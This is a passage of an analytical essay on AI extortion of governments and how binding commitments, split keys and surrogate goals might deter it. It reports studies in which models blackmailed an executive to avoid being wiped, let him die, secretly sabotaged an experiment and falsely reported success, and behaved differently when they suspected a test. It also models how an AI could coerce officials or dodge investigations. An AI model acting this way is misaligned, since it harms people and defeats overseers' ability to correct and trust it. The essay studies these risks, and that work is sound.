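These rates come from a very artificial situation. The researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and the emails ruled out the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib wrote that many of the models would doubtless have tried persuasion first if it had looked promising. He did not find this very comforting, because companies often replace one model with another.

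The models may also have suspected they were being tested. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55 percent of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5 percent of those where it called it a test.

In the scenario, Johnson was an ideal target for extortion because he could meet the demand within minutes, without anyone's help, by calling off the wipe. The researchers varied the models' goals and the threat of replacement but not his ability to cancel the wipe, so the rates don't show what the models would have done if he had been unable to.

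Being unable to concede would not have protected Johnson in some runs, because the harm itself served the model's purpose, so the model didn't need a concession. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told his wife about the affair to create a crisis at home that would distract him from the wipe. Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff about it in order to destroy his credibility. The same was true in an even more contrived scenario, where models could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in a server room. Seven of the ten models tested did so more than half the time.

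### Later models and real incidents

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small repetition of the blackmail and espionage scenarios with four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of them took the harmful action in 48 runs.

Part of the improvement may come from the models recognizing a famous test. According to Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real emergencies. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic found that training a model on situations very similar to the test can suppress blackmail without improving its behavior elsewhere. After such training,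 Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

Other companies' models vary widely in how often they misbehave. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, each containing a threat to the model's aims and an opportunity for misconduct. Its figures cover several kinds of misconduct, including deception, sabotage and coercion, so they are not blackmail rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 4.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2 percent.

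Some newer models resist decisions without threatening anyone, and an AI that can get its way in secret doesn't have to bargain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) told models that they were working on an AI research project and had objected to its next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well.

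The closest case outside the laboratory came in early 2026, when an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him. The maintainer described this in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much the agent did on its own initiative.

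AI companies also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents broke into computer systems without anyone's authorization. There seems to be no public record of an AI system extorting a government on its own behalf, although a government that had given in would have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Demands that a government could make hard to meet

Access to weapons is probably the easiest concession to disable, because governments already worry that soldiers might hand weapons over. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that need a code from higher up the chain of command, so an extortionist would gain little by threatening the crew that guards one. But the locks don't stop the people at the top from releasing the codes.

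Power stations, water systems and telephone networks have many more operators, most of whom need to control their equipment every day. A government can still make some remote access impossible by requiring a person to turn a valve or throw a switch on site. An AI that wanted control of the equipment would then have to keep threatening the people there instead of obtaining one password. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes testing whether a model given a slow computer and an important archive will encrypt the archive and ask for full control of the system in exchange for restoring it. This scenario is a test design rather than observed behavior.

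An AI might also demand a legal act, such as immunity from prosecution or recognition as a person that can own property. In most countries no single official can grant these, and a constitution can make them slow to grant. The AI also has less to gain from a legal act that can be reversed, and a parliament that grants immunity under threat can repeal it after dealing with the threat. But a constitutional ban on any legal standing for AI systems would also prevent the law from giving them duties or powers of their own, which Salib has argued it should do as an incentive for them to behave well.

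Money is much harder to put out of reach, since a government that issues its own currency can't run out of it. The government could forbid its treasury to pay, but the treasury would still have the means. Computing power is also hard to put out of reach because its owners use it constantly. They could switch their machines off, but would then lose the benefit of having them.

An extortionist who demands *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, needs to obtain them only once. A company has to keep the weights on its machines to offer the model to customers, so it can't destroy them as someone might shred a list of informants. But it can limit how fast they can be sent out. If the weights take up a terabyte and the data center's connection sends out only a megabyte per second, transferring them takes more than eleven days. The limit works as a time lock on anyone who tries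 to hand them over remotely, but an employee who can walk out with a disk can bypass it.

### Conceding by doing nothing

Forbearance, which means not shutting down or investigating the AI, is the hardest concession to disable because a government grants it by leaving things as they are. Officials can give in without admitting it by asking for another study or scheduling the shutdown for next year.

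To disable forbearance, a government would need an action that goes ahead without anyone's decision, like the traffic officer's numbered ticket. One way is to reverse the default. Suppose a data center's permission to run an AI system expires every Friday unless three officials renew it. If the officials do nothing, the system shuts down, so the AI needs all three to sign. If each would yield with probability 20 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all three sign is 0.8 percent, as it was for the three people who each held part of a key.

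One weakness of the arrangement is that the officials would sign every week when nothing was wrong, so the AI would only have to ask them to carry on as usual. To prevent this, the rules would have to forbid renewal once anyone had received a threat, but the AI could threaten the three officials privately. A machine could watch for threats instead, but then a false alarm could also trigger a shutdown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment handed to an AI may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene.

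Automatic shutdown also requires the government, or somebody who obeys it, to control the machines. It does not stop copies of the AI running on other machines.

Investigations are even harder to make automatic, because a timer that can switch off a computer can't make someone investigate energetically. Italy's constitution obliges public prosecutors to prosecute crimes, which removes their formal discretion to drop a case. But they still decide which witnesses to interview and when, and a frightened prosecutor can work slowly.

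Still, a coercer who demands inaction needs everyone who could act to hold back. If ten separate bodies can each shut the AI down, all ten must give in to its threat. If each would do so with an independent probability of 80 percent, the chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. A threat terrible enough to sway everyone would raise that chance, as it did for the people who held parts of a key.

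An AI that demands not to be investigated has to find out whether the government is obeying. If the AI can't detect a secret investigation, the government gains nothing by complying, just as a threatened voter gains nothing by obeying when the ballot is secret. For this to work, the government must keep the investigation off any computer the AI can read.

Shutting an AI down may also prevent it from carrying out its threat, unless copies of it survive or it has arranged for the harm to happen anyway. The government does best to act before the AI learns of the plan, following Schelling's advice to finish the act before anyone makes the threat. Alex could blackmail Johnson only because the firm had announced the wipe in emails Alex had access to.

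### Waiting, reach and cost

A time lock deters a robber because he has to leave before the police arrive. An AI that has copied itself to computers its pursuers don't know about may be able to wait. Suppose a government needs 100 days to concede. If defenders have a 2 percent chance each day of finding and disarming the threat, it has only a 13 percent chance of lasting that long. If their daily chance is 0.1 percent, the threat lasts about 90 percent of the time, and the delay does little to deter the AI.

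Some AI systems would need a concession quickly, though. In one demonstration, an AI named Alex had seven minutes left before it was due to be wiped, so a concession that took a day to arrange would have been useless to it. An AI that expects newer and more capable systems to overtake it may also be unable to wait months.

Cutting off communication looks much less promising. A minister can disconnect an extortionist who telephones her, but an AI could write to several million people at once, each in their own language and with details about their own family. It could tell a city's residents what would happen unless the government gave in, and rely on them to plead with the government. Even if the minister never read the demand, she would hear about it from voters the same day.

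Concealing who holds the keys or changing the guards every night may not work either. Alex discovered the affair in ordinary office email, and an AI with similar access could read the guard schedule and learn who could override a lock and where their children went to school.

A government might try to avoid this by leaving the decision to software that applies a written rule. Such software has no children to threaten, but Smith and colleagues pointed out that AI agents depend on their tools and on completing their tasks, both of which a coercer can disrupt. They also noted that a coercer can combine threats with lies, for example to make a target believe that complying is its only way out. The AI can also still threaten the technicians who can change the rule.

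An AI may need almost no effort to make a threat, since it only has to write one more message. That would put it in the position of the sender in the earlier calculation whose threats took little to make, and who was deterred only if *p* fell below about 0.2 percent. In the demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model listed among the drawbacks of blackmail that it might backfire and that it would leave evidence. How much an AI would lose by getting caught depends on its prospects. An AI that could otherwise expect to run for years would risk a great deal by making a threat, while one due for deletion in seven minutes risks almost nothing.

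### Ten holders and one weak link

Suppose ten organizations each have enough computing power to satisfy an AI's demand, and each has a 2 percent chance of yielding, independent of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. The chance that at least one yields is therefore about 18 percent, roughly twice the 9.5 percent that made a threat worthwhile for the robber.

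Each additional holder who can act alone raises the coercer's chance of success, because he needs to coerce only one of them, whereas adding another person to a split key lowers it.

A government would directly control few of the holders. Suppose the ten holders are the government itself, four companies in its territory, three allied states and two rival states. The table shows what happens as more of them become completely unable to concede.

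| Who has become unable to concede | Holders left | Chance that at least one yields |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 18.3% |
| The government | 9 | 16.6% |
| The government and the four companies | 5 | 9.6% |
| The government, the companies and the three allies | 2 | 4.0% |

A government that binds only itself makes very little difference to the chance of a concession. If it binds its companies too, the chance remains just above the robber's threshold. The chance falls well below that threshold only if the government's allies are also bound, and an agreement among allies would not bind their rivals.

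The rivals may also be more willing than the others to concede. A rival state might see the AI's demand as an opportunity, because an AI that owes it a favor could be useful against its enemies. It would then be trading with the AI, which would not need to threaten it. If each rival had a 10 percent chance of yielding, the chance in the last row would rise from 4 to 19 percent, which is higher than in the first row, before anyone was bound.

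Companies may be easier to extort than governments. A firm's directors may care most about the firm's survival, which an AI could threaten by publishing the firm's secrets or disabling its product. An AI could also threaten harm to one country and send the demand to someone in another. If it threatened to poison a city's water in a country that had bound itself not to concede, a company in an allied country might hand over its computers to save the city.

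The 18 percent figure depends on the holders deciding independently. Suppose one threat in a hundred is so terrible that every holder yields, and otherwise each independently yields about 1 percent of the time. Each holder still yields 2 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one yields falls to about 11 percent. Shared fear, which weakens a split key, makes the group somewhat safer here because the cases in which holders yield overlap.

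Holders who know about one another may also hope that someone else will concede. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, suggests that this makes giving in less attractive when a coercer threatens several similar parties at once. A party that gives in may also suffer the harm anyway because others refused. This risk is greater if the coercer needs everyone to comply. If one concession is enough, the holder who fears the harm most can end the threat alone.

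Extortion would be less likely to succeed if no holder had enough computing power to meet the AI's demand alone. If the AI needs computing power from any three of the ten holders, and each still yields with probability 2 percent, its chance of success falls from 18 percent to less than 0.1 percent. That would deter even an AI that loses little by making threats. But large AI companies gain a commercial advantage from concentrating computing power in their data centers, and they would have to give it up. The AI might also accumulate what it needs by extorting one holder this year and another the next.

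To deter threats that take little effort to make without splitting up the computing power, each of the ten holders would need to have about a 0.02 percent chance of yielding, or one in 5,000. Nobody can estimate a government's resolve that precisely.

### What a sovereign can bind

A bank can have a locksmith install a time lock that the bank cannot override. A government has more difficulty binding itself by law, because it can usually change the law.

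In 2019, for example, Britain's Parliament bypassed a restriction that it had placed on itself and intended to last for decades. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two thirds of all members of the House of Commons to agree to an early election. On October 28 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked for one and fell well short of two thirds. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date regardless, which needed only a simple majority. The bill became law on October 31.

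Some laws include a clause that lets the executive suspend them. In 1995 the United States Congress ordered the government to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time if national security required it. Presidents signed the postponement repeatedly for almost twenty years. If a law against concessions had a similar clause, a serious threat would give a president grounds to use it.

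Constitutions take longer to change. The fastest amendment to the American constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, took the states 100 days to ratify after Congress passed it. In Finland, an amendment normally has to wait until after the next parliamentary election. But if parliament declares it urgent by five sixths of the votes cast, it can pass the amendment immediately by two thirds, as it did in 2018 to allow wider surveillance. A credible threat to destroy Helsinki might well produce a five-sixths majority.

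A rule makes conceding impossible only if undoing it takes longer than the coercer's deadline allows. A law that takes three days to repeal prevents a government from meeting a demand due tonight, and a constitutional rule that takes 100 days to change prevents it from meeting one due at the end of the month. But the coercer sets the deadline, and an AI that can safely wait could allow 200 days. The rule would then protect the government only to the extent that defenders could use that time to find and disarm the threat.

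Officials can also break a rule without repealing it. If a minister orders a data center to open its network, the network will be open even if her order was illegal. Parliament can excuse her afterward, and probably would if she had saved a city. The rule then works like the penalty *F* for conceding, which a large enough threat outweighs. Courts might also weaken the rule, by treating a law that required a government to sacrifice a city as Colombia's Constitutional Court treated the ban on ransoms.

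A more promising approach is to make orders to concede ineffective, as Lithuania's law tries to do with orders to surrender. A similar law could excuse engineers from handing over computers or passwords under threat, whoever tells them to. But the engineers could still comply, and the AI could threaten them directly.

A government can make itself unable to concede something by giving control of it to an outsider. If a neutral country holds one of the keys needed to unlock a model's weights, the first country's parliament cannot vote to release that key. The neutral country would also be more likely to refuse, because it would lose less than the first country if the AI carried out a threat there. But this arrangement requires great trust in a foreign government, which might be threatened itself or use the key as leverage.

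Physical changes depend least on anyone's continued consent. If a country has removed the remote controls from its dams, technicians will need months to reinstall them, even if parliament votes unanimously to give an AI control. Nor can a government quickly hand over model weights if nobody has kept a copy. Few of the things an AI is likely to demand can be removed or deleted in this way, because governments and companies want to keep using them.

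### Why an AI might be easier to deter

So far, an AI's abilities have mostly counted against the defense, but they may help it in one respect. Inability to concede deters only a coercer that recognizes it, and an AI may be more likely to do so than human criminals, who are often badly informed. Ransomware gangs, for example, have probably never heard of North Carolina's ban.

An AI might read a country's statutes, budgets and engineering documents in an afternoon. Suppose ten governments claim they can't comply with a demand. Five are telling the truth, and each of the other five would yield with 80 percent probability. A criminal who can't tell which are bluffing estimates a 40 percent chance of success against each and has reason to threaten all ten. An AI that could identify the five bluffing governments from their documents would threaten only those.

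If AI systems can easily predict what people will do, governments that really cannot concede gain a great deal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the side that predicts badly has the advantage, because it can make a commitment that its opponent can verify and must then adapt to. A government that had made itself unable to concede would not need to announce this, because the AI could already tell.

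The same ability exposes false claims of being unable to concede. The Northfield cashier's bluff would not have fooled an AI with the lock's service records. An AI might also know about an override that the government has forgotten, or correctly predict that a parliament would repeal its ban within three days, even though every member sincerely believed otherwise. Most governments are more like the cashier than like a bank with a working lock, so a coercer that judged them more accurately would often raise its estimate of *p*.

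An AI may also be good at committing itself. The essay considers two parties that can read each other perfectly and finds no obvious winner. The coercer might never make the threat because it foresees that the target would refuse. At first sight, it is just as plausible that the coercer proves it will carry out the threat whatever happens, and the target gives in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that ransomware works better if the attackers can credibly promise to restore the data. An AI that could prove it would keep its word would have the same advantage.

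This argument assumes that the AI estimates its chances of success before making a threat, and the evidence that current models do this is mixed. In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 compared five courses of action and noted that a polite email to Johnson was unlikely to succeed in time. A model that reasons like this might well notice that a target is unable to comply. But models in the espionage scenario sent secret blueprints to a supposed competitor without specific evidence that its email was genuine. In the workplace scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 percent of runs, but Zhang and colleagues found that it showed a full understanding of the situation and gave reasons for its choice in only 30 percent. If a model makes threats without considering whether the target can comply, a government's inability to concede will not deter it.

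Researchers could test this by rerunning the Johnson scenario with a wipe that he cannot cancel and emails that make this clear to the model. If models blackmailed him less often than before, that would be direct evidence that inability to concede can deter an AI, at least in a simulation. They would also have to count the runs in which a model contacted his wife without threatening him first.

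## What the binding costs and how it can be limited

A government that could deter AI systems by making itself unable to concede might still decide against it. A mechanism that prevents officials from giving in to an extortionist also prevents them from conceding for good reasons, including in situations nobody foresaw.

### Threats that come anyway

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose Bob has put his money in a trust that he can't draw on, but her button can still destroy the money. If she presses it, he loses $10,000 instead of the $1,000 she demanded, so binding himself has cost him $9,000. He avoids this loss only if the trust deters her. A government in Bob's position might lose a city because it couldn't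 give up a data center.

### Warnings that sound like threats

Some statements that sound like threats are what Schelling called warnings, and it is usually wise to heed them. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gave the example of a bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank would repossess the house for its own benefit, so an owner who refuses to pay on principle loses the house.

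An AI that manages an electricity grid might similarly announce that a city will lose power unless the AI gets more computers. This could be extortion, or the grid may really have outgrown the machines that run it. Suppose a ministry would receive ten such messages, nine of them extortion, and would supply computers worth 100 each time, for a total of 1,000. If it makes itself unable to supply any, the nine extortionists don't send their messages. But it also can't act on the one honest warning, and the blackout does damage worth 5,000.

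### Bargains that nobody can make

Extortion and ordinary trade can have the same payoffs, since in both cases the two sides prefer a deal to no deal. They differ in what would have happened if the two sides had never dealt with each other. Being unable to hand something over prevents both extortion and trade.

This matters because some researchers want companies to make deals with AI systems. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which of an AI's wishes would take little to satisfy and credibly promise to satisfy them, which gives the AI a reason to reveal them honestly. For example, the paper describes a hypothetical AI that would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. If developers guaranteed that reward, the AI would have no reason to try to seize control unless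 the attempt was almost certain to succeed. A company that had made itself unable to give an AI anything could not offer this guarantee.

Companies might also pay an AI to disclose problems. Suppose a company spends 10 a year on computing time in return for reports that lower its annual chance of a disaster costing 10,000 from 3 to 1 percent. It gains 190 a year on average. The target in the earlier examples lost only 20 on average to extortion, so a company in its position would lose far more by binding itself than it would save.

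A rule could forbid only payments made after a threat and allow rewards the company announced in advance. But an AI that had secretly planted a flaw could then report it and collect the reward.

### Automatic action and false alarms

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust. If Soviet retaliation had been automatic, nobody could have intimidated Petrov into holding back, but he also couldn't have corrected the mistake.

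An automatic shutdown of an AI carries a smaller version of this risk. Suppose the AI makes a real threat once in ten years, and the detector that triggers the shutdown raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On average, there will be between three and four false alarms for each real threat, so nearly four in five shutdowns will be mistakes. If hospitals rely on the AI, each mistake could harm patients. Anyone who wanted the AI switched off could also forge a threat to trigger the detector.

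### Taking the decision away from elected leaders

A constitution that makes it impossible to concede commits the government to letting people die whom it could have saved. The legislators who adopted it may have had a different kind of threat in mind. Leaders in office when the threat comes cannot weigh the demand against the lives at stake, and voters have nobody to remove from office if the result is a disaster.

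Defenders of such a rule can answer that constitutions take other decisions away from leaders who might act badly under pressure. If binding makes every citizen safer, they might all agree to it before anyone knows which city an extortionist will choose. But binding may make most people safer while putting others in more danger. For example, it might lower the annual risk of dying in such an attack from 2 in a million to 1 in a million for most people, but raise it to 5 in a million for residents of the capital, because the remaining attackers prefer to strike there.

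Courts may also object to a law against concessions. A 2005 German law let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down, reasoning that the state would be using innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. A law against concessions is easier to defend, because the extortionist does the killing, but it would raise a similar question about whether the state may sacrifice victims to protect others.

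### The locked cockpit door

Before September 2001, American airline crews followed the Common Strategy, a plan the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved. According to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*, an FAA spokeswoman said that the strategy called for negotiating with hijackers and that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers. Earlier hijackers had mostly wanted money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country, so conceding usually saved the passengers.

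According to *Staff Statement 4*, from the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, the strategy let crews admit hijackers to the cockpit in some circumstances. Cockpit keys were widely available, and the doors were too weak to prevent forced entry. Nobody knows exactly how the hijackers got into the cockpits that day. Once inside, they could fly the aircraft themselves and no longer needed anything from the crew.

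Congress then required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors so that nobody could force them open from the cabin, and to keep them locked in flight except when authorized people needed to pass through (Federal Register, 2002). It also restricted which crew members could have a key. A hijacker who held a knife to a flight attendant could no longer make her unlock the door, because she had no key. In June 2002 the FAA's *Security Considerations for the Flightdeck on Foreign Operated Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) extended the requirement for better cockpit security to foreign airlines.

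No American airliner appears to have been successfully hijacked since, but this is weak evidence that the doors work. According to AVweb, no American aircraft had been hijacked in the 15 years before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission dated the last hijacking that involved American controllers, FAA management and the military to 1993. Airports also tightened screening after 2001, more air marshals flew, and passengers had a new reason to fight back.

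The doors also stop only one kind of concession. In March 2016 a man wearing a fake explosive belt forced an EgyptAir crew to divert to Cyprus. A strong door can keep such a man from flying the aircraft into a building, but the pilots can still give in and fly him where he wants to go.

### Germanwings flight 9525

The designers of the new locks had to allow for pilots falling unconscious. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, explains how the lock worked on the Airbus A320 that the German airline Germanwings flew from Barcelona toward Düsseldorf on March 24, 2015. Someone in the cabin could type an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody in the cockpit reacted, the door unlocked for five seconds. If someone there moved a switch to "lock", the door stayed locked and the keypad stopped working for five minutes. Moving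 the switch again started another five minutes.

The designers assumed that pilots who did not respond needed help, and that pilots who refused entry were keeping out a hijacker. They did not plan for a pilot who would refuse entry because he wanted to crash the plane.

About half an hour after takeoff, the captain left the cockpit. Within thirty seconds the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone outside requested entry. The flight recorder picked up calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not answer. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

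Sixteen months earlier, a similar crash in Namibia had killed 33 people. The captain of a Mozambican airliner was alone in the cockpit after his co-pilot went to the toilet. The autopilot's altitude settings were changed, which sent the aircraft into the ground while someone knocked on the cockpit door.

But a lock can also protect an aircraft from its own captain. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent and left the cockpit. He tried to get back in with his code, but passengers held him down, and the co-pilot landed safely with the help of an off-duty captain. The BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The lock gives control to whoever is inside, so it helps only if the danger is outside.

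The Germanwings and Mozambican crashes killed 183 people in total, and the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000. If the chance that the doors have prevented one attack on that scale is more than about 6 percent, the expected number of lives saved exceeds the number lost in the two crashes. Even this comparison may overstate the deaths caused by the doors, because a pilot who gets back into the cockpit may still be unable to save the aircraft. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 returned to the cockpit after his co-pilot had put the aircraft into a dive. He tried to pull up while the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and the crash killed 217 people.

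The American team that recommended stronger cockpit doors in 2001 judged the safety risks small compared with the danger of another attack. That judgment may have been correct, but BEA found that neither the original rules nor their later refinements fully accounted for an attacker already inside the cockpit.

### The override dilemma

After the Germanwings crash, an obvious remedy was to let a locked-out pilot open the cockpit door whatever the person inside did. BEA considered a fingerprint reader, and a key that a pilot would take with him when he left. But a hijacker could wait until a pilot went to the toilet, hold a knife to his throat and force him to use either one. Almost any way to undo the binding creates the same problem, because a coercer can demand that the target use it.

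BEA also considered moving the door behind the front toilet, so that pilots could use the toilet without leaving the protected area. This would keep the possible rescuer inside, but passengers would lose a toilet. BEA judged that all these designs either weakened security or added expense for little security benefit. It considered hijackers a greater threat than another case like Germanwings, and recommended no change to the doors.

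A cheaper way to keep a potential rescuer in the cockpit is to have a flight attendant enter whenever one pilot leaves. Europe's aviation safety agency recommended this three days after the crash. BEA thought it would make suicide harder, but that letting another person into the cockpit could create new risks. The German pilots' union believed these risks outweighed any gain, according to The National's *Germanwings probe seeks clearer rules on pilots mental health*. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017.

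A target that needs an override can add a delay to it. This works when the coercer has less time than the rescuer, but on flight 9525 the rescuer had less. The first request for entry came about six and a half minutes before the crash, so an override that took five minutes and that the co-pilot could not cancel would have opened the door with about a minute and a half left. A hijacker on an aircraft with hours of fuel could have waited out the same delay. A delay suits a government better if it only wants to be able to repeal a mistaken law, since it may not mind waiting 100 days.

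Another option is to require several people to approve the override. As with a split key, each additional person makes extortion harder but rescue less certain. In the Germanwings crash, controllers on the ground noticed the descent within three minutes and called the aircraft repeatedly, but the official emergency phase began only about a minute before impact. If the captain had needed their permission, then to approve his request before the emergency phase, they would have had to decide whether he was trying to save the aircraft or acting under threat.

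An expiry date lets a government escape a mistaken law without an override, because the law lapses on that date unless parliament renews it. An extortionist can't make the law lapse sooner, but can wait for the date or threaten members just before they vote. Parliament can reduce this danger by renewing a five-year law every year, so that it always has at least four years to run. But if the law proves harmful, it stays in force for at least those four years.

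The binding can also be limited to the most dangerous concessions, as it is with the cockpit door. A government could make itself unable to release nuclear codes or model weights but still be able to pay money or postpone a shutdown. This protects less than a complete binding, because an extortionist who would accept money or a postponement would still have a reason to make threats. But in an unforeseen disaster, officials would still have something to offer, and they would not first have to prove that the emergency was real. For a government that cannot predict what it will face, this looks more useful than any of the other limits.

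### Conceding some of the time

A target can also concede sometimes, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains this with a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Suppose the second player considers an even split fair but is offered only $4. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she still usually gets the $4. The first player, who keeps $6 if she accepts, gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer half.

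In extortion, the fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat, so the target has to keep the coercer's average gain below zero. The thresholds calculated earlier are therefore the highest rates at which a target can safely concede. The limit is just under 9.5 percent for the robber in the first example and about 0.2 percent for the sender of cheap threats.

The target can safely concede much more often if carrying out the threat would hurt the coercer badly. In the essay's version of Chicken, a driver gains 5 if he makes the other swerve, but each loses 100 if they crash. A fair arrangement would give each 2. The second driver can safely swerve 97 percent of the time, because a 3 percent chance of a crash brings the first driver's average gain below 2. If the robber always carried out his threat and lost 1,000 by doing so, the target could concede about 91 percent of the time.

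The coercer must believe the target will stick to these odds, which is hard to prove. He can see whether the target conceded to someone else but not whether it drew lots first, so one concession may convince him that it always gives in. A government could draw lots in public, but a commenter on the essay wondered how anyone could do this without being accused of gambling with lives.

The target also has to know roughly what the coercer would gain. Suppose it concedes 9 percent of the time because it thinks the prize is worth 100 to him. If the prize is really worth 1,000, he profits by about 80 per threat on average. The essay therefore advises never conceding to a coercer whose payoffs are completely unknown.

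Haggling creates another loophole. In the $10 game, the first player could demand $9 and then offer an even split if the second player refuses. Since she accepts $9 about half the time, he would average about $7. To prevent this, she has to turn down every offer that follows a refusal, even a fair one, so she loses some of the freedom the method was meant to preserve.

Another commenter objected that the coercer can ignore the target's policy just as the target ignores his. The essay recommends conceding with the same probability even against an opponent who will never change course. This does not stop him from making the threat, but it lets the target sometimes avoid the harm by conceding, which would be impossible if the target had made itself unable to concede.

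### Redirecting threats toward something harmless

With a surrogate goal, a target can go on conceding as often as before. In the earlier example, Bob's software agent cared as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on advertisements against him. Suppose the agent gives in to 60 percent of threats, and Bob loses 100 each time. When it refuses, Alice carries out the threat half the time, and each ordinary threat she carries out does Bob 10,000 in harm. Bob then loses 2,060 per threat on average. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, he loses only 60. She still collects just as much, so the surrogate goal makes refusal harmless to Bob without discouraging extortion.

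In an April 2026 study, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to see whether the model gave in equally often to both.

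The researchers first had to change how the models normally reacted to threats. Some models seemed never to give in, so even without a surrogate goal they would have treated both versions alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both habits.

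Of the methods described earlier, further training did slightly better than splitting the task into three conversations. Models learned better from their own earlier answers to ordinary threats than from answers by GPT-4, a more capable model.

A model that cares about burning money might also try to prevent it when nobody has made a threat. Tests of this covered 1,216 situations, including some in which a fire endangered banknotes. The three-conversation procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and further training changed them by about 9. Explaining the idea in writing changed them by more than 10 when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

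These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and may not hold for current ones. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-conversation procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

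If Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal or doesn't believe in it, she makes the ordinary threat and Bob is no worse off than before. Someone who has made himself unable to concede is in much more danger if the coercer doesn't know that he can't.

Surrogate goals don't help against a coercer who wants the harm for its own sake. They are also hard for a government to adopt, because a minister can't decide to care as much about an AI wasting its own computing time as about a poisoned reservoir. She would have to leave the decision to software that had this goal, and the AI would have to believe that she wouldn't take it back.
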